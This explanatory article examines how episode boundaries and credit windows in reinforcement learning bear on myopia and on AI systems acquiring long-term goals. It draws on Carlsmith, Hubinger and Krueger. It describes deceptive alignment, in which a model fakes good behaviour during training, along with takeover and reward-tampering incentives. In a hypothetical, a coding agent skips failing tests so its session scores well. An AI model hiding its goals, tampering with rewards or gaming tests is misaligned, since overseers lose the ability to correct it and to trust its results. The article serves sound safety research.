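# Episode boundaries in multi-turn, memory-equipped and continually learning AI systems

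## What is an episode, and why does myopia need one?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, an episode is one bounded run of activity, such as a game, a trip through a maze or an attempt at a coding task. An AI system is myopic if its training rewards only what happens within the current episode, or if its actual goals don't extend beyond that episode. Both definitions depend on where the episode ends. The end is obvious in a board game, but there are several plausible, conflicting places to put it for an AI agent that works for days, keeps notes and edits files that other people use.

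### One game of chess

A program that learns chess by playing faces a *state*, the position on the board, at each move and picks an *action*, a legal move. The environment then returns a numerical *reward*. In their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They advise against rewarding captures, because the program might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. The program chooses moves according to its *policy*, a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In a modern program, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's *weights* are the numbers that determine what it computes. Training adjusts the weights so that moves with good results become more likely.

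"Good results" has an exact meaning here. The *return* of a move at time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that move until the game ends at time $T$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

In chess, every term but the last is zero, so each move in a won game has a return of +1, including the opening blunder. The final subscript matters for myopia because the sum stops at $T$, so nothing that happens after the game can change the return of a move within it. Sutton and Barto also describe the end of an episode as a state that leads only back to itself and always gives zero reward, so summing rewards to infinity gives the same return as stopping at $T$.

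Some tasks, such as operating a robot with a long working life, have no final step $T$. For these "continuing" tasks, the designer usually picks a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^{k-1}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39 per cent of its full value. Later rewards count for less, but there is no point after which they are ignored. Even in the textbook, the episode is partly the designer's choice, because some tasks can be treated either way. In its pole-balancing problem, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or treat all the attempts as one continuing task, with discounting and a reward of −1 for each fall.

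The end of a chess game does four things at once. It settles the reward, which no later event can revise. It resets the world by returning the pieces to their starting squares. It clears the program's working memory of the lines of play it was calculating. And it prevents anything, such as notes or an opponent's fatigue, from carrying over to the next game. Sutton and Barto write that "the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended." Because of this, they almost never need to tell one episode from another, so they drop the episode number from their notation.

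In a Swiss-system chess tournament, the organisers pair players who have similar scores, so a strong player can give away half a point in the first round to meet weaker opponents later. Chess players call this the Swiss gambit. It makes sense only because the first result affects later pairings and the player cares about the tournament as a whole. In the textbook training setup, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, and the system is trained to maximise reward only within the current episode.

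Only the weights carry over from one game to the next, which is how the program improves. A move in the tenth game changes them slightly, and so changes how the program plays the eleventh. The move's return doesn't include this effect. Safety researchers worry about a system that takes the effect into account anyway.

### Why safety researchers wanted myopia

The worry is that a system will give up something it values now to gain influence later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training, describes the usual version, in which an AI with goals that extend past the episode may seek high reward during it because low reward would leave that AI, or others with similar values, with less power afterwards. A system whose goals don't extend past the episode has no such reason. It may still have bad goals, but it gains nothing by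 waiting to act on them.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot in a grid in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but it has acquired the goal of reaching corner B. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in either of those, an update permanently replaces its goal with A. The example assumes the robot knows all this. If it goes to B on the first run, it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A twice first, it can then reach B three times. A robot that counts all five runs therefore pretends during training that its goal is A, while a robot that counts only the current run goes to B on the first run, where its developers can see the fault and training corrects it.

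In this example, myopia removes the reason to hide the wrong goal, but doesn't stop that goal from forming. *Risks from Learned Optimization* accordingly lists an objective that extends across weight updates as the first of three conditions for what it calls deceptive alignment. The other two are that the system has some model of what training selects for and that it expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

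*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic AI, a theoretical design based on the same idea. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator and communicates by text on a screen. The agent picks actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give zero reward. The agent's rewards for that episode are therefore fixed before its words can influence anyone outside, so a plan to gain power in the outside world would bring it no reward, even if it could carry the plan out.

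This design keeps only part of what the end of a chess game provides. The agent learns from the record of all its earlier episodes, and the operator can leave, change the world on its advice and return, so much may carry over into the next episode. The safety argument depends on the reward being settled and the agent ignoring later rewards. This suggests that the four endings are not equally important for myopia, at least when the designer can write the agent's objective directly, as Cohen and colleagues do. The designer of a neural network can't do this and has to rely on what training happens to reward.

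Cohen and colleagues point out that the argument has a gap even in theory. The agent must also believe that outside events cannot affect its reward. Its past experience might fit two models of the world equally well, one in which the reward is what the operator gave and one in which the reward is whatever the computer's memory holds. Under the second model, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process that later tampers with that memory. Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour models that need little memory to simulate an episode. They prove that the agent eventually settles on a harmless model, with a probability that approaches one as this preference gets stronger. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The algorithm is also far too computationally demanding to run.

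"Myopic" also has a stricter sense. Sutton and Barto use it for an agent with a discount rate of zero, which cares only about the next reward. A chess program that considers only the current game is myopic in the episode sense, but it isn't myopic in this stricter sense if it sacrifices a rook for a mate ten moves later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models so that each step earns credit only for its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The paper notes that this removes the incentive reinforcement learning gives for multi-step schemes, but that a model could still pursue them for some other reason, such as a character its developers had instilled. The same caution applies to whole episodes, since what a trained system cares about can differ from what training rewards.

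### From chess moves to tokens

The chess scheme carries over to language models with little change. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) compares chess with dialogue, where the state is what the speakers have said so far and the action is the next word or sentence. Strictly, a language model works with *tokens*, numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. Software around the model turns the user's request into tokens, and the model responds with more tokens, which may form an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs a program. For a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again.

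Every call has a size limit, the *context window*, which covers input and output together. The model keeps no record of its own between calls, so when the user writes a second message in Codex, the software sends the earlier conversation along with it. The context window therefore serves as working memory, like the chess program's, and Anthropic uses the phrase "working memory" for it in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code.

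Several units of activity build on this. Researchers who train agents often use *turn* to mean one message or action by the model followed by a reply from the user or a tool. Bolin and Anthropic's glossary use it more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the model's final answer, which Bolin says can include hundreds of tool calls. The narrow sense suits questions about reward better, since each reply gives the model something new to act on. A *conversation* is a series of turns with a shared history. A *session*, in Claude Code, is a conversation tied to a folder on the user's computer, with its own context window. An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own context, and a company can run many instances from the same weights at once.

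*Fine-tuning* means further training of an existing model, on chosen examples or by reward. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, generated for training, and is the closest thing a language model has to a game of chess. In a typical setup for coding, the software makes a fresh copy of some files, the model works on them, an automatic check assigns the reward, and the software deletes the copy. The four endings coincide at that point, as they do at checkmate.

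### One coding agent's week

Suppose a firm gives a coding agent five days to replace the login system of its online shop. The agent works as Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own coding agents. We also assume that the AI developer scores each session by whether the tests passed in the session's last run, and that it later trains on the logs.

On Monday the agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. By midday its context window is nearly full, so the software replaces the history with a summary (compaction), and does so again in the afternoon. Some tests of the payment page keep failing. The agent wrongly concludes that they fail at random, leaves them out of the last run and saves a note that later sessions can ignore them.

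Tuesday's session starts without Monday's conversation, but the agent still has access to its notes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that each new session gets a fresh context window, into which the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index. Such notes are *persistent memory*, information saved outside the weights for use in later sessions. The agent finds Monday's note and skips the payment tests. All the tests in its last run pass, and the session scores well.

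On Wednesday the agent uploads its changes to the shared repository, where two programmers and another agent start to build on them. It also alters the structure of the live customer database. The user could still undo the edits to local files, because Claude Code snapshots each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots cannot cover databases or other remote systems. Ending the turn does not reverse the changes either. Bolin writes that the agent's closing message in Codex marks a "termination state", but that the main product is often the changed code, which stays on the machine.

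On Thursday, customers find that they cannot pay, and a programmer traces the fault to Monday's work. Monday's score stays the same unless someone changes it. On Friday, the agent repairs the fault and finishes the job, and the user closes the last session. The transcripts remain on disk. Six weeks later, the AI developer fine-tunes the next version of the model on a large batch of scored logs, including those from that week.

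| In chess, the end of the game… | For the coding agent, this happens… |
|---|---|
| settles the reward | at the close of each session, before the payment fault comes to light |
| resets the world | for local file edits, only if the user rewinds them; for the database and the colleagues' work, not at all |
| wipes working memory | in part at each compaction and fully with each new session, though the user can reopen an old one |
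| leaves nothing to inherit | at no point: Tuesday inherits the note, the colleagues inherit the code, and the next model inherits the logs |

The episode here could be the turn, the context window, the session, the whole week, or even the period that ends with the next model. How we judge the agent's behavior depends on which we choose. If the session is the episode, Monday's note had an effect beyond the boundary when it raised Tuesday's score, and myopia was meant to make such effects pointless. If the week is the episode, writing notes for the next day is ordinary planning, though this note was a bad one. The developer can't settle the matter by choosing a label, because what they call an episode may differ from the period over which training rewards effects.

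## Which stretch of time does training actually reward?

In *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, Carlsmith (2023) uses *intuitive episode* for a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward and that developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a user's chat with a chatbot. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time after an action that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing. Developers have to work out the incentivized episode from the details of their training process.

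What developers call an episode often matches the incentivized episode, because they tend to use the word for a period that ends in a reward and a reset. Where the two differ, safety depends on the incentivized episode. *Scheming AIs* gives an example in which no AI could seize power, or even control of its own reward, for at least six months. If a model wants only reward within the current episode, and the episode is shorter than six months, it has no reason to help with a takeover. It even has a reason to report other AIs if it learns they are plotting one and reporting them would bring reward before the episode ends. This offers little reassurance if training rewards effects over a longer period than the developers think.

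### How long it could be

The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. Carlsmith points out that if training started on 1 January 2023 and finished on 1 July, the episode can't exceed six months, because no update to the model could have depended on anything that happened after training ended. By the same reasoning, the limit for an action in June is less than a month. The episode may be far shorter than these limits, since updates don't always depend on everything that happens during training.

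Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. Nothing that happens in the eleventh minute affects an update, so training doesn't penalize the model for ignoring it. But the trained model may still care about the eleventh minute. It could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and this goal might score just as well, or score a little worse and persist because training doesn't remove every goal that falls short of the best score. Carlsmith notes that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some humans care about what happens trillions of years from now.

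### The credit window

Carlsmith explains all this in words, but a standard family of algorithms, policy gradients, allows a more exact version. After the model takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_{t+H} - b\bigr)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The bracket is a single number, the *multiplier*, which scales the step. It is the sum of the rewards that arrive between time $t$ and time $t+H$, minus a baseline $b$, which is usually an average of such sums. The update makes the action more likely if the sum is above the baseline and less likely if it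 is below.

$H$ is the *credit window*. For a chess program, it runs to the end of the game, and the sum of rewards is then the return $G_t$. The formula doesn't include the reward at time $t+H+1$, so an action at time $t$ gets the same update whether it leads to a very good or a very bad outcome at that point.

### Two days, two windows

An example from Carlsmith illustrates what the window does. Each day, an agent either takes +1 reward for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent, and we choose to call each day an episode. Suppose the agent currently gives half the time and received nothing on the first day.

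With a window of one day, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0. The average is 0.5, so the multiplier is +0.5 for taking and −0.5 for giving, and training makes the agent less likely to give. With a window of two days, we add the next day's reward. The second day's agent earns 0.5 on average from its own choice, plus 10 if it received a gift, so taking on the first day now earns 1.5 and giving earns 10.5.

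| First day's action | Total reward, one-day window | Multiplier | Average total reward, two-day window | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Give | 0 | −0.5 | 10.5 | +4.5 |

In the simplest policy, a single weight sets the probability of giving. With a step size of 0.1, one average update moves that probability from 50 per cent to about 49.4 per cent under the one-day window, and to about 55.6 per cent under the two-day window. The agent and its world are identical in both cases. If training stops at the end of the second day, the second day's agent can't earn any reward for a gift under any window, because the gift arrives on the third day.

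After talking to several people who know more about reinforcement learning than he does, Carlsmith thinks that at least some algorithms reinforce what the agent did within the episode and not whatever got it into a good episode. With a one-day window, these algorithms wouldn't teach giving just because an agent that gives more often will more often wake up to a gift and a high reward. But he is still somewhat confused about this. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it has received a gift and thinks the odds are even, so it expects 5 from giving and 6 from taking. If there is a gift, its reward will be much better than expected, and perhaps this surprise reinforces giving.

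The formula resolves this, at least for plain policy gradients. If the agent gives half the time, the baseline is 5.5. On a day with a gift, the multiplier is +4.5 for giving and +5.5 for taking. On a day without one, it is −5.5 for giving and −4.5 for taking. Yesterday's gift adds 10 to both options, so over many days the multipliers still average −0.5 for giving and +0.5 for taking, as before. A lucky day reinforces whatever the agent happened to do, so a few updates could drift either way by chance, but there is no steady push towards giving. The argument requires today's choice to be a fresh draw from the policy, unrelated to yesterday's luck. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in 2020 and found that those trained with plain policy gradients learned to take, though some other training methods could lead agents to give.

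### Influence and credit

When people ask whether there is a boundary between two episodes, they may be asking whether influence crosses it or whether credit does. Influence crosses if there is a *channel*, such as saved memory, files, users, training data or weights, through which an action in one episode can change a later one. Credit crosses if a later reward enters the update for the earlier action. Either can cross without the other, and it is also possible for both or neither to cross.

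| | Credit stops | Credit crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence stops** | A chess program starts each game from a fresh board, and each result counts only for the moves in that game. | Each game starts from a fresh board, but the program's reward for every move is its total score over a ten-game match. |
| **Influence crosses** | The coding agent's note from Monday raises Tuesday's score, but the developer scores each session separately. | The developer scores the whole week, so Tuesday's test results count towards Monday's decision to write the note. |

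In the ten-game match, the updates for earlier moves include the results of later games, which those moves can't affect. These extra rewards make training noisier but don't change the average update. Training teaches a model to sacrifice reward now for reward later only if its current actions can affect the later reward and the updates credit that reward to those actions. The incentivized episode therefore ends where either condition stops holding.

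Developers can therefore produce myopia by training or by isolation. Myopia by training requires only that credit stop at the episode boundary. The channels between episodes stay open, so a model that has goals beyond the episode for some other reason can still act on them, and the coding agent can still leave notes. Myopia by isolation requires that the model's influence stop at the boundary. It works whatever the model's goals are, but it fails if the developer overlooks a channel. Boxed Myopic AI, the sealed-room design, relies mostly on training between episodes and uses isolation to protect the reward during an episode.

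Credit can cross an episode boundary unnoticed, although it looks easier to control because it depends on the developer's own code and records. Carlsmith warns against treating the prediction of a single token as an episode and concluding that a language model is never rewarded for preparing for later tokens. In the standard design for language models, the calculations for later tokens use the results of calculations for earlier ones, and training adjusts the earlier calculations to improve both the earlier and later predictions.

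Selection between whole models can also reward behavior, and the formula above leaves it out. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and then keeps whichever does best in the last game. Even if each update counts only the current game, an agent that could sacrifice an early game to do better in the last one would be more likely to be kept. He thinks this *outer loop* of selection may influence the agents much more weakly than the updates do.

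Developers can also lengthen the window retroactively. If the coding agent's developer lowers Monday's score because of the payment fault found on Thursday, and only then trains on the logs, Thursday's events affect the updates for Monday's choices, and a one-day window becomes a four-day one. The corrected score is more accurate, which is a good reason to make the change, but *Scheming AIs* warns that regularly editing old rewards could teach a model to care that nobody ever edits them. If its reward is a number in a database, such a model would have a reason to gain power and keep it for as long as someone might change the number.

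### Paying today for tomorrow's results

Suppose a company wants a model that maximises its profit over the next year. It could let the model act, wait a year and reward it according to the profit, but it couldn't repeat this often enough to train the model. Carlsmith describes a shortcut in which an overseer judges whether the model's short-term behaviour will lead to long-term profit and immediately rewards the model based on that judgment.

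In the two-day example, the window could stay at one day while an overseer watches the agent send its gift, predicts that it will be worth 10 tomorrow and adds 10 to today's reward. Giving would then earn 10 and taking would earn 1. The average is 5.5, so the multipliers would be +4.5 for giving and −4.5 for taking, the same as with the two-day window. The agent would learn to give, even though no reward from the second day enters the update.

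Under Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode here is one day rather than two. He counts only consequences that happen before the updates and affect them in the normal causal way. This excludes forecasts, though he recognizes that a perfect forecast would produce the same updates as the real event, as though information had travelled back in time.

This seems right to careful readers of the formula only because overseers make mistakes. If the agent sends an empty box and the overseer takes it for a gift, a reward based on the overseer's forecast reinforces the trick, whereas a reward measured over two days would reflect that the box was empty. But with a forecast, the agent can't raise its reward by interfering with the second day, because the overseer has already settled it. MONA, which proposes rewarding each step partly on an overseer's judgement of its usefulness, depends on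 this advantage. A reward measured over two days gives the agent a reason to get the gift delivered, but also to tamper with the second day's score.

The shortcut may also instil a long-term goal, often on purpose. If the overseer judges well and is hard to manipulate, the model may do best by pursuing profit, just as an employee with a perceptive manager might do best by focusing on the job instead of on pleasing the manager. But Carlsmith expects rewards based on forecasts to be less precise than rewards based on results. An overseer may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to everyone else. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account. Developers who rely on forecasts are therefore less able to tell which of several long-term goals they are training.

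Developers could instead lengthen the period that training actually rewards, for example to a month. The model would then receive credit for actual results, but if it wanted only reward within the episode, it would also have a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that could succeed within that month.

### Is the definition confused?

The credit window limits which rewards enter an update. Carlsmith makes the stronger claim that we can know "by definition" that training isn't directly pressuring the model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. We can test this claim with his gold-coin model. Suppose wanting coins for ever is a simpler goal than wanting them for ten minutes, and leaves the model more capacity for finding coins. The model with the longer goal then collects more coins in every ten-minute run, and training favours it. Carlsmith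 grants that it is natural to say training directly pressures the model towards the longer goal in this case. He still calls it a beyond-episode goal, because the updates depend causally only on what happens in the ten minutes, but he concedes that a precise definition "might get tricky".

A comment under Carlsmith's post argues that the concept is confused, because defining which events cause the updates doesn't determine what the updates make a model care about. If developers could read a model's goals from its internal workings and rewarded it immediately for caring about the distant future, they would be training long-term goals about as directly as one can imagine. Yet Carlsmith's definition would not count this as direct pressure, since no event in the distant future affects the updates. The commenter would prefer the name "incentivizing episode", because the definition only specifies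 which period does the incentivizing.

The commenter is right about this. The window limits which rewards enter the update, but the update changes the weights, and the same weights determine how the model treats events at any distance. So Carlsmith can't infer from the definition that training creates no pressure towards long-term goals; that has to be established for each training process. But the objection doesn't affect the second half of his basic argument against expecting such goals, which is that training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward inside the window for the sake of something later, unless the model is deliberately playing along with training to protect its goals. This follows from how the updates work, whatever we call the episode.

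The commenter goes too far in the other direction by treating the whole of training as the episode, on the grounds that we can rule out pressure only from consequences that come after training ends. With a one-day window, we can also rule out pressure from later days of training, because tomorrow's gift doesn't enter today's update and an agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The commenter also argues that directness doesn't matter, since anyone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small. The analogy fails because a model can care about the next ten minutes without caring about all time. In the ordinary coin case, such a model can earn full reward.

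Part of the disagreement is about how strong the pressure has to be. The commenter accepts that training may rarely make a long-term goal *necessary* for high reward, but expects that it will quite often make one *more likely*. The commenter is unsure how often training would favour long-term goals over strictly short-term ones. Carlsmith worried that his choice of term would give readers too much comfort about time horizons. He recommends examining the details of a training process to find out what it rewards, and also running experiments, because some of the incentives are counterintuitive.

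## Can a myopic learner still learn to invest in its future?

A myopic learner can learn to invest in its future under some training methods. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small environments in which an agent can give up some reward now to get more one step later. Carlsmith notes that agents trained by plain policy gradients on the current step's reward alone learned to take the reward now. When the researchers added an outer loop that copied high-scoring agents over low-scoring ones, many agents learned to invest instead, although the rewards were unchanged.

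Krueger and colleagues were worried about systems that change their own inputs. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, which means that a learning system changes the distribution of its own future inputs. Snow on the roads changes the inputs of a crash predictor trained in summer, but this shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause it. Some auto-induced shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The idea goes back to a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

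An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually behaves that way. On the news site, the incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. It may stay hidden from an algorithm that doesn't track how its recommendations change the readership. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too hard to work out which articles drive readers away.

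A learner may still show a behaviour when the incentive for it is hidden. A recommender with no incentive to change readers' tastes may change them by accident, and it has no incentive to keep them fixed either. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with neither incentive, since they don't want it to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

If a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, we can't easily tell whether the incentive was hidden or the task was too hard. The researchers therefore made their environments simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments *unit tests*, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

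### A game against one's past self

The main unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the other player is the agent itself, one step earlier. The agent's reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

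In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating now moves the agent to the lower row for the next step, where either action earns 1 more. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. If an agent cooperates with probability $p$ on every step, its average reward is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

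The first term is the reward the agent gains from having cooperated last time, and the second is the reward it gives up by cooperating now. The agent can't observe which row it is in. Its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting.

An agent fails this test if it cooperates, because cooperation represents investing in its own future inputs. The designer has tried to rule out such investment by setting the discount rate to zero, which makes the agent myopic in Sutton and Barto's strict sense. The plain policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, almost always passes, for the same reason that the agent in Carlsmith's gift example learned to take when its credit window was one day.

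Krueger and colleagues also built a version of the test for supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict given answers. The system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. Ordinary training passes this test too.

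### Adding an outer loop

*Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel. Each trains as usual for a fixed number of steps, called the *interval*. An outer loop then scores the learners, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly varies settings such as the *learning rate*, the size of each update. Most tuning methods adjust only such settings, but this one also copies the weights, so it can directly select a policy that happens to cooperate.

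With this outer loop, agents often failed both tests. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that agent.

In this experiment the outer loop scored each agent only on the reward from the last step of the interval, and cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so the result can't be explained by the outer loop scoring agents over a longer period than the updates do. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time has usually just cooperated, so it is usually in the better row. By the formula above, it averages a reward of −0.05 per step,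 compared with −0.45 for an agent that cooperates 10 per cent of the time. The outer loop picks up this difference because it compares agents whose earlier choices put them in different positions, whereas REINFORCE compares two actions from the same position.

The paper's appendix works through an example with five agents, an interval of one step and no other training. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. The example covers the first two steps below, after which Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle repeats. Following the payoffs further gives a different result:

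| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 2 over agent 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 again |
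| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

Two steps later, all five agents cooperate and earn 0 again. An agent gains from defecting only on the first step after cooperation, so a defector does well briefly, then falls behind the agents that kept cooperating.

The example shows how cooperation survives but not how it starts. The first agent to cooperate in a population of defectors earns −1, and with a one-step interval the outer loop immediately overwrites it. In the experiments, each agent began with a random probability of defecting, so some were cooperative from the start and could be copied. A longer interval would also help the first cooperator, because the outer loop scores only the last step and the initial −1 wouldn't count.

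To test whether a longer horizon can also produce cooperation by itself, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop. It adjusted the policy to maximise total reward over the whole interval. With this outer loop, agents learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. Widening the credit window is known to have this effect, but here the wider window belongs to the outer loop and doesn't appear in the settings of the agent's own learning algorithm.

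### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, another standard algorithm, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. It estimates how good each action is and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the average reward the agent had received after taking that action. On 10 per cent of steps, the agent explored by picking at random. The discount rate was again zero, so no later reward entered either average. Yet in three of the five runs shown in the paper's main text, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

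Krueger and colleagues explain this by the correlation between present and past actions. An agent that is cooperating has probably just cooperated, so cooperating tends to earn it 0 rather than −1. This can't be the whole explanation, because exploration removes the correlation as long as the agent's preferred action stays the same. Suppose the agent prefers to cooperate and defects on only 5 per cent of steps, since half of its random picks are also cooperation. Whatever it does now, there is a 95 per cent chance that it cooperated on the previous step. Cooperation then averages −0.05 and defection averages 0.45, so the agent should soon switch to defecting.

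The averages pool rewards from periods when the agent preferred different actions. Suppose the agent has spent half its time preferring cooperation and half preferring defection. Most of its cooperative actions come from the cooperative period, when they earned about 0, and most of its defections come from the other period, when they earned about −1/2. Pooled over both periods, cooperation averages about −0.10 and defection about −0.41, so cooperation looks better. When the agent returns to cooperating, its occasional defections earn 1/2 and raise the average for defection. If that average overtakes the one for cooperation, the agent starts to defect, earns −1/2 repeatedly and soon switches back. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07.

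This result was fragile. According to the appendix, the researchers had to give the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and start it in the better row. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Even with it, the agent mostly cooperated in only 10 of 30 runs, including the three in the main text, and learned to defect in the other 20. Once established, cooperation continued when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they haven't proved that it would last forever. The Q-learning result therefore shows that a zero discount rate doesn't guarantee myopia, but gives little reason to think such failures are common. The evidence from population-based training is stronger because it didn't depend on an artificial memory.

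### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they can't collect on their own investments. It works as follows:

1. The developer sets up as many copies of the environment as there are learners and puts one learner in each.
2. Every learner takes one action and receives its reward.
3. Every learner moves to the next copy in a fixed order, while the effects of its action stay behind.
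4. The learners act again, each starting from the situation that another learner left.
5. The outer loop scores the learners before any of them has returned to a copy it used earlier in the interval. This requires more learners than there are steps in the interval.

A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra 1 goes to the next learner in that copy. The outer loop ranks the learners against each other, so cooperating lowers a learner's score and raises a rival's. Swapping also breaks the correlation that Q-learning picked up, because a learner's last action no longer determines which row it is in.

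In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run produced mostly cooperative behaviour. The exception was with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Chance may play a part, since in such a small population a few lucky scores can determine which policies the outer loop copies.

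Swapping learners between copies of the environment stops a learner's past actions from affecting its own future only if the copies don't influence each other. If cooperating in one copy also improved conditions in the next, the learner could move there and collect the benefit itself. Such influence is easy to prevent in a simulated game, but much harder to prevent among agents that edit the same code repository or serve the same customers.

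### Swapping fails on a simulated news site

The researchers then simulated the news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much they like the top article's topic, and their interest in the topic always rises. The recommender therefore changes its audience whatever training method the developer uses. The experiment tested whether an outer loop would make the change faster or larger.

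With 20 recommenders, an interval of ten steps and copying based on accuracy, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed interests more overall. With or without it, one type of user typically came to dominate the site within a few hundred steps. The pattern was the same in other versions of the simulation, as long as the mix of users started roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

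A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it is better at finding articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more change than those without it, and at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But a narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the change in users. Holding it constant therefore doesn't fully separate skill at prediction from influence over the audience.

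Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change here. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning worse. All the copies of the site began with the same users, but their audiences soon diverged, and a recommendation that suited one audience could be wrong for the next. This problem didn't arise in the unit tests because the best myopic action was the same in every copy.

### Outer loops and language models

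Developers have since applied population-based training to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a model in parallel on puzzles, mathematics, coding and personal-assistant tasks. They regularly scored the copies on separate validation tasks. If a copy in the bottom quarter trailed the leader by a wide enough margin, the software replaced its weights with those of a stronger copy. On all four benchmarks, the population did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

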